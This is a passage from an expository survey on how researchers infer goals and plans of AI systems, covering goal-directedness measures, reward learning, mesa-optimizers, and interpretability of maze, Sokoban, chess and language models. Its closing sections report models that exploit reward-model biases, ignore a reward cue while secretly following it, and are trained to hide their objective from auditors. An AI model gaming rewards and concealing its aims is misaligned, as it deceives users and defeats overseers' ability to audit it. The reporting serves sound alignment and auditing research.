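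MEG = max over β of the average of [ln p(a | s) − ln(1/n)]

Here n is the number of actions, and the average is over the system's actual behavior. The measure is the improvement over random guessing, using whichever level of competence fits best.

Suppose a mouse with no ice to worry about can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best fit is β = ln 2, which predicts the right direction with probability 0.8. The average of ln p is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG is 0.19. The same calculation gives the other rows here:

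| Goes towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 100% of the time | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| Never | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets as high a MEG score as one that always reaches it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give avoidance a negative score instead, but they kept the simpler version. They see MEG as measuring how unlikely it is that the system's performance is an accident, and consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success.

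When the goal is unknown, the method takes the highest MEG over a class of utility functions, which can identify the wrong goal. In one experiment, a program had to reach any of several goal squares while avoiding a cliff. As goal squares were added, MEG for the real goal fell, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying. But MEG for the best-fitting goal stayed high, because the program always went to the nearest goal squares and its behavior looked like an attempt to reach only those.

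MEG also depends on which variables the analyst includes. Any system that follows a fixed rule gets the highest possible score if the proposed goal is to take exactly the actions it takes. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would therefore reveal very little. MEG is poor at separating means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system can affect an outcome only through some intermediate step, its score for the step will be at least as high as its score for the outcome. Kenton and colleagues' test can separate the two, but only for a system that adapts.

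### Many rewards for one behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. Murphy's learnfun, which turned a recording of a game into an objective, was a simple attempt at it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 that more than one reward function can fit the same behaviour. Suppose a robot always takes the shortest route to a charging station. A reward of 1 for arriving would explain this, and so would a reward of 10, or a reward of 1 with a small penalty for each step. A reward of zero for everything also fits, since every route is then equally good.

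Several reward functions can fit equally well even with infinite data, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). They work out how much ambiguity remains for different kinds of evidence, such as expert demonstrations or comparisons between two courses of action, and whether that ambiguity matters for what the analyst wants to do next. For instance, multiplying every reward by ten never changes which action is best.

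These results mostly assume that the system is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They split an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes any biases or mistakes. An analyst who knows exactly how someone behaves in every situation still has many pairs of p and R to choose from. For a chess player who usually wins, they include:

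| What the player values | How the player chooses moves |
|---|---|
| Winning | Fairly well, with some mistakes |
| Losing | By getting everything backwards, with the same mistakes reversed |
| Nothing | Always plays these moves, whatever the reward |
| Playing exactly these moves | Takes the largest immediate reward |
| Avoiding exactly these moves | Takes the smallest immediate reward |

Choosing the simplest explanation can't distinguish a player who is trying to win and is good at it from one who is trying to lose and is bad at it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes both p and R. Putting a minus sign in front of both turns the first row into the second and adds almost nothing to that length.

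The last three rows are even more of a problem. Any correct explanation has to contain enough information to produce the player's moves, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the moves. "Always plays these moves" adds only a few symbols to that description, so it's about as short as an explanation can be. A realistic account of a person also has to specify their biases. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and the account would have to include the size of each effect. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, without a formal proof, that this makes the realistic explanation longer than the silly ones. One could design a programming language in which the realistic explanation is shortest, but only by already knowing that explanation.

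Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an analyst needs normative assumptions, which can't come from observation alone. These are assumptions about what people are likely to value or what counts as reasonable. People infer one another's goals all the time and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions.

### When the goal is known but the beliefs aren't

Bellot and colleagues show that an analyst who knows an AI system's goal can still fail to predict what the system will do. They assume that the system has a model of how the world works and always chooses the action that is best according to that model. They also assume that the model correctly predicts the effects of the system's actions in the environment where people have observed it. In their example, the system picks one of two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. The analyst wants to know what it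 will recommend for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a healthy level.

Two models of the patients fit everything the analyst has seen, including how often each combination of blood pressure and outcome occurs. The percentages are the shares of patients with a good outcome:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
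| Patients on the second drug, model 1 | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, model 2 | 80% | 40% |

In both models, A works for half of the 40% of patients whose blood pressure is already healthy, and B works for all of them. The models differ on how the other 60% would respond if the drug changed their blood pressure, which nobody has observed. A could therefore work for 20% to 80% of all patients, and B for 40% to 100%. Without knowing which model the system has, the analyst can't rule out either recommendation.

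The ranges would be narrower if more patients had healthy blood pressure to begin with. In general, Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when behaviour is enough to rule out an action, which depends partly on how common the new conditions were in the old environment. This limits Dennett's approach, because a goal that predicts a system's behaviour well in familiar conditions may predict little about its behaviour in new ones, where people most want predictions.

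### What looking inside can rule out

An analyst with the weights or a memory image has more evidence than behaviour alone, but that evidence can still fit more than one description of the goal. Suppose a chess program considers three moves, scores them 3, −1 and 5, and plays the third. One analyst says that it maximises the score. Another defines cost as minus the score, giving costs of −3, 1 and −5, and says that the program minimises cost. Both descriptions fit every byte of the machine's state. A third analyst could say that the program values cost and always picks the move it values least, and nothing in the bytes would refute that claim either.

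A definition can settle what makes a description a goal. If a goal is an outcome that a system selects its actions to bring about, then a program that selects moves leading to checkmate has the goal of winning. This definition is one of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions. It is harmless for a chess program, but would be much less so for a person who keeps smoking while trying to stop.

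Internals are more useful for ruling out mechanisms the system doesn't have. If the analyst changes the score of the third move from 5 to −5 and the program plays the first move instead, it doesn't just play the same moves whatever the reward. If its code looks several turns ahead and contains no list of rewarded moves, the "exactly these moves" explanations fail as well. The analyst in the medical example could in principle find out which of the two models the system uses. MacDermott and colleagues also think reverse engineering might reveal which variables a system's goal is about, in a way that would hold in new environments, but in 2024 they considered behaviour more practical to study.

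Even in a chess program, the score may not be exactly the goal. If the program scores positions by counting pieces, one could say that its goal is to have more pieces, or that its goal is to win and the piece count is a rough guide. In a neural network, the analyst also has to find the score first. The experiments on causal abstraction showed that an analyst with a flexible enough map can find almost anything, even in an untrained network.

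### The training objective and the learned one

A network's training objective may not be its goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) distinguishes being optimised for something from optimising for it. Training optimises every network for its training objective, but the network itself might not optimise for anything. It could be a large collection of reactions that happened to score well in training.

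A network could also learn to run its own optimisation, comparing possible actions or plans by some internal standard. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer and the training algorithm the base optimizer. The two can have different objectives. If every maze in training has cheese in the top right corner, a network that seeks cheese and one that seeks the corner will get the same reward, so training won't favour either. Inner alignment is the problem of making the learned objective match the intended one.

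An analyst has to work out whether a network is optimising for anything and, if so, what its objective is. The training objective is a good first guess at the network's objective, but it is very little evidence about whether the network has one.

### Searching for the objective directly

Colognese and Jozdien want a method that could scan a network and find its objective without first working out everything else. They start from the properties an objective should have. The objective must contain information about the target, and the part of the network that selects actions must use it. In a changing environment, the objective will probably include up-to-date information, such as the target's current location.

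Colognese and Jozdien tested this on maze-solving networks. They predicted that probes would recover the cheese's location better from the later layers of a network trained to reach cheese than from those of a network trained to reach the top right corner, and the results matched. But probes also recovered the position of the mouse, which the network needs to choose a path but which isn't part of its goal. Colognese and Jozdien admit that their properties can't yet separate an objective from other information that helps select actions. They also had no way to find the part of the network that selects actions, so they guessed that it was in the middle or later layers.

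John Wentworth's proposal, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, would go further and change the objective. It has three steps:

1. Find the network's internal concept for whatever people want it to pursue.
2. Find the internal process that searches for ways to achieve a target.
3. Rewire that process so that the concept becomes its target.

This would remove the inner alignment problem, because people would set the learned objective themselves. They would still have to choose a good target, and Wentworth wouldn't trust the method with a superintelligent system, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. The method also assumes that the network has a suitable concept and a general search process that can accept different targets. Wentworth's evidence for such a process comes from people, who can figure out how to do almost any task they are given at work.

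Several readers doubted that trained networks would contain such a process. One pointed out that a model that can perform 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans. It would need to start with a few good plans, and most of its skill would lie in finding those. Changing how it compares them would leave that skill aimed at the old target. Wentworth replied that some shortcuts work for any target. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance to a destination is a useful guide wherever the destination is.

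Another reader used the chess program Stockfish as a counterexample. Someone could redirect its search to keep as many pawns as possible. But Stockfish is strong partly because it has specialised rules for judging which moves are likely to win and tables of solved endgames, which would be almost useless for keeping pawns. So although Stockfish has an explicit score, the aim of winning is also built into many other parts of the program. A network without an explicit score might have its whole goal spread out this way. Treating the network as trying to win would still predict its moves, but an analyst who searched it for a single objective wouldn't find one.

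## Goals and plans found inside game-playing networks

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) was an early search for a goal inside a trained network. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network to find a piece of cheese in random mazes. The cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right, so training rewarded heading for the cheese and heading for the top-right corner almost equally. When the cheese was somewhere else, the network went to it in some mazes, ignored it and headed for the corner in others, and occasionally reached neither.

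### Cheese or corner

Mini and colleagues first tried to predict the network's choice without looking inside it. They took about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square. For each maze, they measured the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese, and the number of steps from the split to the cheese. A simple statistical model using these distances predicted the choice 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The network was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was close. The straight-line distance from the split to the cheese seemed to affect the choice even when the number of steps was the same, although it makes no difference to how soon the reward arrives. But leaving this distance out lowered the accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and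 Mini and colleagues were cautious about the effect.

The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. A convolutional layer moves a small grid of weights across a picture and computes each point of its output from a few neighbouring points of its input. The output is therefore another set of grids, called channels, laid out like the picture. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels of 16 × 16 values, or 32,768 activations in total. Mini and colleagues looked at these channels and found 11 with high values where the cheese was.

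To test whether the network used these channels, they replaced the values in all 11 with values from another maze, much as in an interchange intervention. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the swap changed the most likely move at the split in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour largely through the cheese's location, but they must also carry some other information. A broader measure, the change in the network's move probabilities averaged over every square of 30 mazes, showed a smaller difference. It was 1.26% when the cheese could be anywhere in the other maze and 0.88% when it was in the same place.

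They could also redirect the network by changing a single activation. When they set one value in channel 55 to 5.5, the network often went to the matching part of the maze instead of the real cheese. This worked less well the farther the chosen square was from the route to the top-right corner. Changing one value in each of the 11 channels helped only slightly, raising the typical probability of each correct step towards the chosen square from 0.647 to 0.695. Moving the real cheese worked better than any of these edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find. They also didn't find channels for the corner, or the part of the network that chooses between the corner and the cheese.

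In another experiment, Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner made the network more likely to go there, but subtracting it had no effect. If the vectors measured how strongly the network was drawn to each place, adding and subtracting should both have changed its behavior. Subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze, which suggests that the edit changed whether the network detected cheese without changing whatever makes it approach cheese. In Chalmers's terms, the 11 channels look more like a belief about where the cheese is than a desire for it.

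### Planning in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner is stuck there, and one careless push can make the level impossible. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced a type of network that plays Sokoban well. It has three convolutional layers with a memory that carries over between moves, and it runs all three layers three times before each move. Each pass through the three layers is called a tick.

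The network learned from a reward of 10 for finishing a level, 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for taking one off and −0.1 for every step, without being given the rules or a search procedure. But it solved more levels when the experimenters made it wait before its first move, which suggested that it was using the extra computation to plan.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that such a network plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows on the board, these predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward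 from the targets. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, the predicted routes became more accurate over the 15 extra ticks.

To test whether the network acted on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the activations to favour the long one. In levels where the agent had two routes, it took the long one 90.1% to 98.8% of the time, depending on which layer they edited. In levels where a box had two routes, the figure was 56.2% to 80.6%. Edits of similar size based on untrained probes worked no more than 34% of the time on average. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, consisting mainly of examples in which the network started on a route that was blocked or could be improved, and then changed it.

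Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied another network of the same type in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Their probes predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The agent often walked in circles at the start of a level. Its plan changed 60% faster while it was circling than at other times, so circling probably gives the network more time to compute.

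### How the weights build a plan

Some of the same researchers then looked for the plan without probes, inspecting all 96 channels of the network's memory by hand for *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They classified 59 as path channels, where a high value at a square typically means that a box or the agent will move in a particular direction from there. Twenty of the path channels are about boxes, ten are about the agent, and 29 combine several directions. Of the other 37 channels, eight mostly mark targets, eight hold the agent's next move, and 21 had no clear meaning.

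This simplified example shows how the network builds a plan. The agent has to push a box from A1 to the target at C3. The floor above and to the left of this area is free, so the agent has room to push.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | box | floor | wall |
| B | floor | wall | wall |
| C | floor | floor | target |

1. Kernels that read the picture start short paths next to the objects. At A1, they put a high value in both the "down" channel and the "right" channel. At C2, they put one in the "right" channel, because a box pushed right from C2 lands on the target.
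2. Other kernels extend these paths one square at a time. "Down" spreads from A1 to B1, and "right" spreads from A1 to A2. "Right" also spreads backward from C2 to C1.
3. The wall at A3 creates a negative value in the "right" channel. The extension kernels carry this value back to A2 and then A1, which removes the dead end.
4. Channels for different directions suppress each other at the same square. "Down" is now the stronger of the two at A1, so it wins.
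5. Turning kernels, which link the channels for different directions, connect the "down" path from B1 to the "right" path at C1.

The finished plan has "down" at A1 and B1 and "right" at C1 and C2. Other channels compute where the agent has to stand for each push, and they select its next move.

Taufeeque and colleagues could read much of this process from the weights. In a "right" channel, for example, some kernels move values one square right and others move them one square left. These weights encode the rule that pushing a box right moves it one square right. The turning kernels have smaller weights than the straight ones, so a path tends to continue straight until something blocks it. The network also has separate channels for moves more than about ten steps away, which lets it plan for two boxes to cross the same square at different times and in different directions.

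To test the pruning step, the researchers used a larger level in which a path growing back from the target took a wrong turn and hit a wall. Normally, the negative values at the wall spread back along the path and the network found the right route. When the researchers forced those values to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall. They then repeated the intervention on cases, drawn from 512 levels, in which part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a negative value. The intervention prevented the weakening 85% of the time in the channels for distant moves, but only 49% of the time in those for imminent moves. The second figure may be lower because negative values in those channels also have other functions, such as suppressing rival directions.

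### Testing the path channels

If the path channels store the plan, erasing their memory should lower the solve rate more than erasing the other channels' memory. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by resetting a group of channels at every step, so that the network had to recompute them from the current picture. The solve rate dropped by 57.6% when they reset the 59 path channels and by 10.5% when they reset the other 37. To compare groups of equal size, they also reset a random 37 of the path channels, and the solve rate dropped by 41.3%.

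They then edited the channels to change the agent's next action. The last two rows show the best results of the earlier probes.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-move channels, averaged over the board | 99.7% |
| Next-move channels at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
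| Box movement, using a probe | 82.5% |
| Agent movement, using a probe | 20.7% |

The first two rows are weak evidence of planning, because those channels come just before the output. The box channels are better evidence, since changing the route stored in them changes what the agent does. The agent channels score lower because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan.

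Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, gave similar results. An automatic method found 28 to 36 planning channels in each, and all four had kernels that extended paths forward and backward. Most also showed the pattern in which directions suppress one another. The results are therefore much less likely to be a quirk of one network, though all five networks had the same design and played the same game.

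Understanding the kernels also helped the researchers get the network to solve much larger levels. It had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and on a 40 × 40 board its paths faded after 10 to 15 squares. The researchers strengthened the kernels that maintain its memory, and the network then solved a 40 × 40 level. The main text says that they multiplied the weights by 1.4, but the appendix says that 1.2 worked and that at 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop and other activations became chaotic.

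The explanation doesn't yet cover how the network decides to switch from one box to another and back. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle's shape sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason.

### Does the Sokoban network evaluate its plans?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't generate several plans, evaluate each one and choose the best. They had trained a probe to find the value of each plan, but it didn't work. In the later paper, they argue that the values in the path channels work somewhat like an evaluation. Targets strengthen a path, walls weaken it, and the stronger of two conflicting paths wins.

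This evaluation doesn't match the training reward. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, so a longer path should get a lower value, but the path channels don't take length into account. The network usually picks the shorter path because paths grow at a limited speed and the shorter one connects first. Taufeeque and colleagues confirmed this on a level with a 13-step route and a 7-step route. When they started the network with both paths almost complete, each two squares short of the target, it chose the longer one. When they left the longer path three squares short and the shorter path two squares short, it chose the shorter one.

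The network behaves as if it prefers short routes, but the researchers found nothing in the path channels that compares route lengths. An analyst who inferred the network's goal from ordinary play would probably include "use as few steps as possible" and so wrongly predict its choice in this experiment.

### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network is a transformer with 109 million parameters and one token for each of the board's 64 squares. It processes a position in a single pass and gives each legal move a probability. Even without search, it is rated over 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

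Jenner and colleagues used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version didn't. In one, White gives up a knight, Black's pawn takes it, and White delivers checkmate with a rook. The researchers count each side's turn separately, so the rook move is the third move. They asked whether the network already represents it when choosing the first. They had three kinds of evidence:

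- **Squares.** They replaced the activations on one square with those from a slightly altered position. In layer 10, doing this to the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The largest effect from any unrelated square averaged 0.55.
- **Attention.** One attention head often copies information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting that single connection to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together did much less.
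- **Probes.** A simple probe predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy. On a network with random weights, it managed 15%.

These results are good evidence that the network uses information about a future move, since the first two come from interventions. But the researchers chose difficult puzzles that the network solved, and in 83% of them the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a piece. The effects were weaker in the remaining 17%. The study also followed only one line of play, so it didn't show that the network compares several lines.

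*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found similar but weaker signs of the fifth and seventh moves. The attention heads involved varied with the type of puzzle, including whether it ended in checkmate. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which the network gave about equal probability to two good first moves. Disrupting the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. This suggests that the network takes both lines into account, but Cruz couldn't tell whether this was true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

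### When the network finds the right move and plays another

Looking ahead doesn't always determine what Leela plays. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, it would have chosen the winning move at a middle layer, but its final output was a different move. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", and in 45.6% of them the winning line ended in checkmate.

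Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles and got broadly similar results. The network still represented the winning line, but the last layers favoured safer moves. Most of the winning lines involved sacrificing a piece, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When the researchers edited the activations to make the network respond less to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same edit made it solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved.

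The network has a second output, which estimates who will win from a given position. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move the network chose. To get these estimates, the researchers had to give the network each new position separately. The full engine does this during its search, but the network on its own doesn't try out moves and compare the results, so it can choose a move that its own evaluation ranks lower.

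The training objective doesn't explain the mistake either. Leela's training rewards it for matching the moves that a search explores most. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of the search went to the winning move. They think the network learned a preference for safety that works well in ordinary games and misapplied it in these unusual positions.

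In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), Lin, Jin and colleagues traced a similar mistake in a newer version of Leela. In one position, White could checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture. Removing one of White's own pawns, which had nothing to do with the checkmate, raised the probability to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn on the board but switching off the feature that detected it had almost the same effect. Lin and colleagues concluded that the network gave too much weight to defence.

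They also compared the features behind the network's top two moves in many positions. On average, the two moves shared only 7% of their most influential features, and 1.6% when the network was confident. This fits the idea that the network processes several moves in parallel, but it doesn't show that the network predicts and compares their outcomes.

### Comparing the three networks

| | Where is the target? | Where is the plan? | What evaluates outcomes? |
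|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | At least 11 channels track the cheese, but nobody has found the corner | None found | None found |
| Sokoban | Several channels mark the targets, and kernels respond to them in the picture | 59 path channels | Possibly the strength of competing paths |
| Chess | No single location found | Partly on the squares of future moves | A separate output, which doesn't directly choose the move |

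Researchers have not found a part in any of these networks that stores a target, compares the expected outcomes of several plans and chooses among them. They could easily redirect the maze network but found no plan in it. The Sokoban network very clearly contains a plan, but whether it evaluates plans is debatable. The chess network has an explicit evaluation but can make moves that contradict it.

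One could therefore say that the networks have learned rules of thumb and have no goals. This seems most plausible for the maze network. The rule "go to the cheese if it's close, otherwise go up and to the right" accounts for much of its behaviour, and the redirection experiments would work equally well on a network that followed it. Mini and colleagues prefer to say that the network has several goals and that the maze affects which one it pursues. The evidence doesn't clearly favour either description.

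The case for a goal is stronger in Sokoban. Each kernel follows a simple local rule, but simple rules can together carry out a search, as the instructions in an ordinary chess program do. It matters more whether the network finds new ways to reach the same outcome when the situation changes. Bush and colleagues give examples in which it made plans for levels with extra boxes and targets, and changed its plans when walls appeared or disappeared. It is therefore reasonable to say the network selects its actions to get boxes onto targets. Like most networks whose training has ended, it would probably fail Kenton and colleagues' stricter test, because fixed assumptions about what a push does are built into its kernels.

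Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer whose learned objective is the strength of its paths. This is a fairly generous use of the term, since a strong path mostly indicates that a route is available and has grown quickly. The network finds and chooses routes, but the experiments don't show that it evaluates how good the results would be.

Leela seems to combine looking ahead with heuristics, and the forgotten puzzles show that the heuristics can override what it finds by looking ahead. Its usual behaviour fits the goal of winning, but someone who relied on that description would wrongly expect it to always play a checkmate that its middle layers had found.

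### How the game board helped

The visible board made all of this work much easier. The maze network's channels have the same layout as the maze, so Mini and colleagues could find the cheese-tracking channels by looking at them. Taufeeque and colleagues could label a path channel by comparing its high values with the route a box later took, although many channels were offset from the board by a square or two. Jenner and colleagues expected the network to represent future moves on the squares involved because its output already represented moves that way. Researchers could also use the rules of the game to choose which concepts to look for, as with Othello-GPT.

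The researchers could also check their interpretations against the game. Lin and colleagues tested theirs with rules they wrote about chess positions. A feature they interpreted as detecting the player's own pawns was right every time in their sample, but some features for complicated tactics were right only about two-thirds of the time. Jenner and colleagues needed to know the best line of play before they could look for it in the network, which is partly why they used only puzzles that Leela had solved.

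An analyst with an unlabelled set of weights may have none of this help. The hidden units of Kundu's small Atari networks, for example, have no spatial arrangement. If someone had shuffled the positions within each Sokoban channel and rearranged the weights to match, the network would have played the same moves, but the connected paths would have looked like scattered points. The researchers would have had to work out which position matched which square of the board before they could see a plan.

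## Looking for goals inside language models

A language model has no channels laid out like a board, so an analyst can't find a plan by looking at its activations. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) used probes instead. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a task much like the maze network's. The model received a grid written as text, with one token per square, and had to reach a goal square one move at a time, reasoning in writing before it moved. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and their layouts from open floor to mazes.

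### A map and a plan in a grid world

The model's behaviour mostly fit the goal in the prompt. Its moves were optimal 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% of the time on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just moving towards the same corner every time.

Keys were an odd exception. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. When the researchers removed the door and left the now useless key, the model still collected it in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. When a grid had two equally short routes and one passed a useless key, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. An analyst who saw only these runs might infer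 that collecting keys was a second goal.

The researchers recorded the model's activations at the end of the prompt, just before it began to reason, to find out what it represents. They trained a probe to predict from these activations and a square's coordinates whether the square holds the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Repeating this for every square produces a map. A probe with a hidden layer got about 70% of squares right, and 76% on 11 × 11 grids. The map was blurred, because the probe found 83% to 99% of the goal squares but also labelled their neighbours as goals. Its best single guess for the agent or the goal was on average less than two steps from the true position, even on the largest grids.

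A linear probe got only 39% of squares right on the 11 × 11 grids, which Arghal and colleagues took as a sign that the model stores the map nonlinearly. This is weak evidence because the answer depends on how the probe's inputs, the activations and the coordinates, combine. A weighted sum can't capture that combination, as with the black and white discs in Othello-GPT. The probe would fail even if the model stored the goal's row and column as two plain numbers.

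After the model reasoned, the map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, but the next move became easier to predict. A second probe, which predicted ten moves at once, got the first one right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after. It was better at getting the first five moves all right when it used activations from before reasoning, but it still succeeded only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would succeed 0.1% of the time, which is a weak baseline because routes often run straight for several squares. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model from roughly representing the whole route to choosing the next step.

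The decoded map may also explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded map, so the model could have been pursuing the goal with a false belief about where things were. But overall, its moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded map (about 87% against 82.5%), so the model must use more than the decoded map.

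Interventions gave weaker results than the probes. The researchers replaced activations with those from a grid with the agent or the goal in a different place. This changed the model's choice of move only when they edited every layer at once, and only at the tokens for the grid or at the last token before the answer. Editing a single layer at the tokens where the probes had read the map had no effect, so nobody has shown that the model uses that copy of the map.

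### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Poetry provides better causal evidence of planning. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet about a carrot. The first line ends in "grab it", and by the end of that line the model was already representing possible rhymes for the second, such as "rabbit". In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues found signs of the same plan in a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and tested whether it affected the second line.

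They used two language models as translators, one to turn an activation into a written description and the other to turn a description back into an activation. The description of the line break after "grab it" mentioned rabbits repeatedly. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then translated both versions back into activations. They added the difference between the two to the model's own activation at the line break:

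h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

Here h is the original activation, Δ is the difference, and α sets the strength of the edit. When the edit was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" replaced "rabbit" as the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat.

A second experiment makes it less plausible that the edit simply made the word "mouse" more likely. Opus 4.6 had to name a random odd number, but its instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token's activation and edited the activation to match. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random edit. The changed words didn't include any answer, so the edit probably affected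 how the model represented the reward.

A planned rhyme fits the usual definition of a goal, but it lasts for only one line. Auditors are more interested in goals that persist across conversations.

### An objective planted on purpose

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic describes giving a model a lasting goal so that researchers could practise finding it. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that imitates human judgement to score responses. Anthropic invented 52 biases that reward models might have, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate, even if the recipe is for an omelette.

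Anthropic first trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents that described all 52 biases as the findings of a fictitious University of Oxford study. It then trained the model to exploit 47 of them. The resulting model readily disclosed its goal of getting high scores, so Anthropic also trained it to hide this goal, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such disclosures.

The other five biases tested whether the model had a general objective. If it had learned 47 separate habits, it should have ignored these five, but it exploited biases that its training had never rewarded. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that reward models supposedly score them highly, so Anthropic concluded that the model's objective was to please reward models. Anthropic also tested the model with new biases introduced only during testing, much like Kenton and colleagues' test of whether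 a system adapts. The model may instead have learned to act out whatever it read about reward models, without aiming for a high score, and an auditor would find it hard to tell the difference.

Anthropic gave the model to four teams of researchers who knew nothing about how it had been made. Only three of the teams could also search a representative sample of the training data. After an open-ended investigation, each team learned of one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason.

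The three teams with training data succeeded, and the team without it failed. Each successful team found the small set of documents about reward models, and could then get the full list of biases by reading them or by asking the model about the subject. On the best team, one researcher found the documents in 90 minutes. The researcher used a sparse autoencoder, gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", and looked through the active features until one for reward-model biases turned up.

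Auditors also got clues just by talking to the model. It rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. When they wrote the start of its answer as a made-up private note about what not to mention, the model sometimes continued the note with a reminder to avoid discussing reward models.

### The training data or the autoencoder?

Anthropic at first thought that the autoencoder had extracted knowledge the model was hiding, but later found the documents just as well without looking inside the model. It did this by searching the training data for text similar in meaning to the sentence that the best team used. That sentence resembles the documents, since both are about unwanted behaviour in AI systems.

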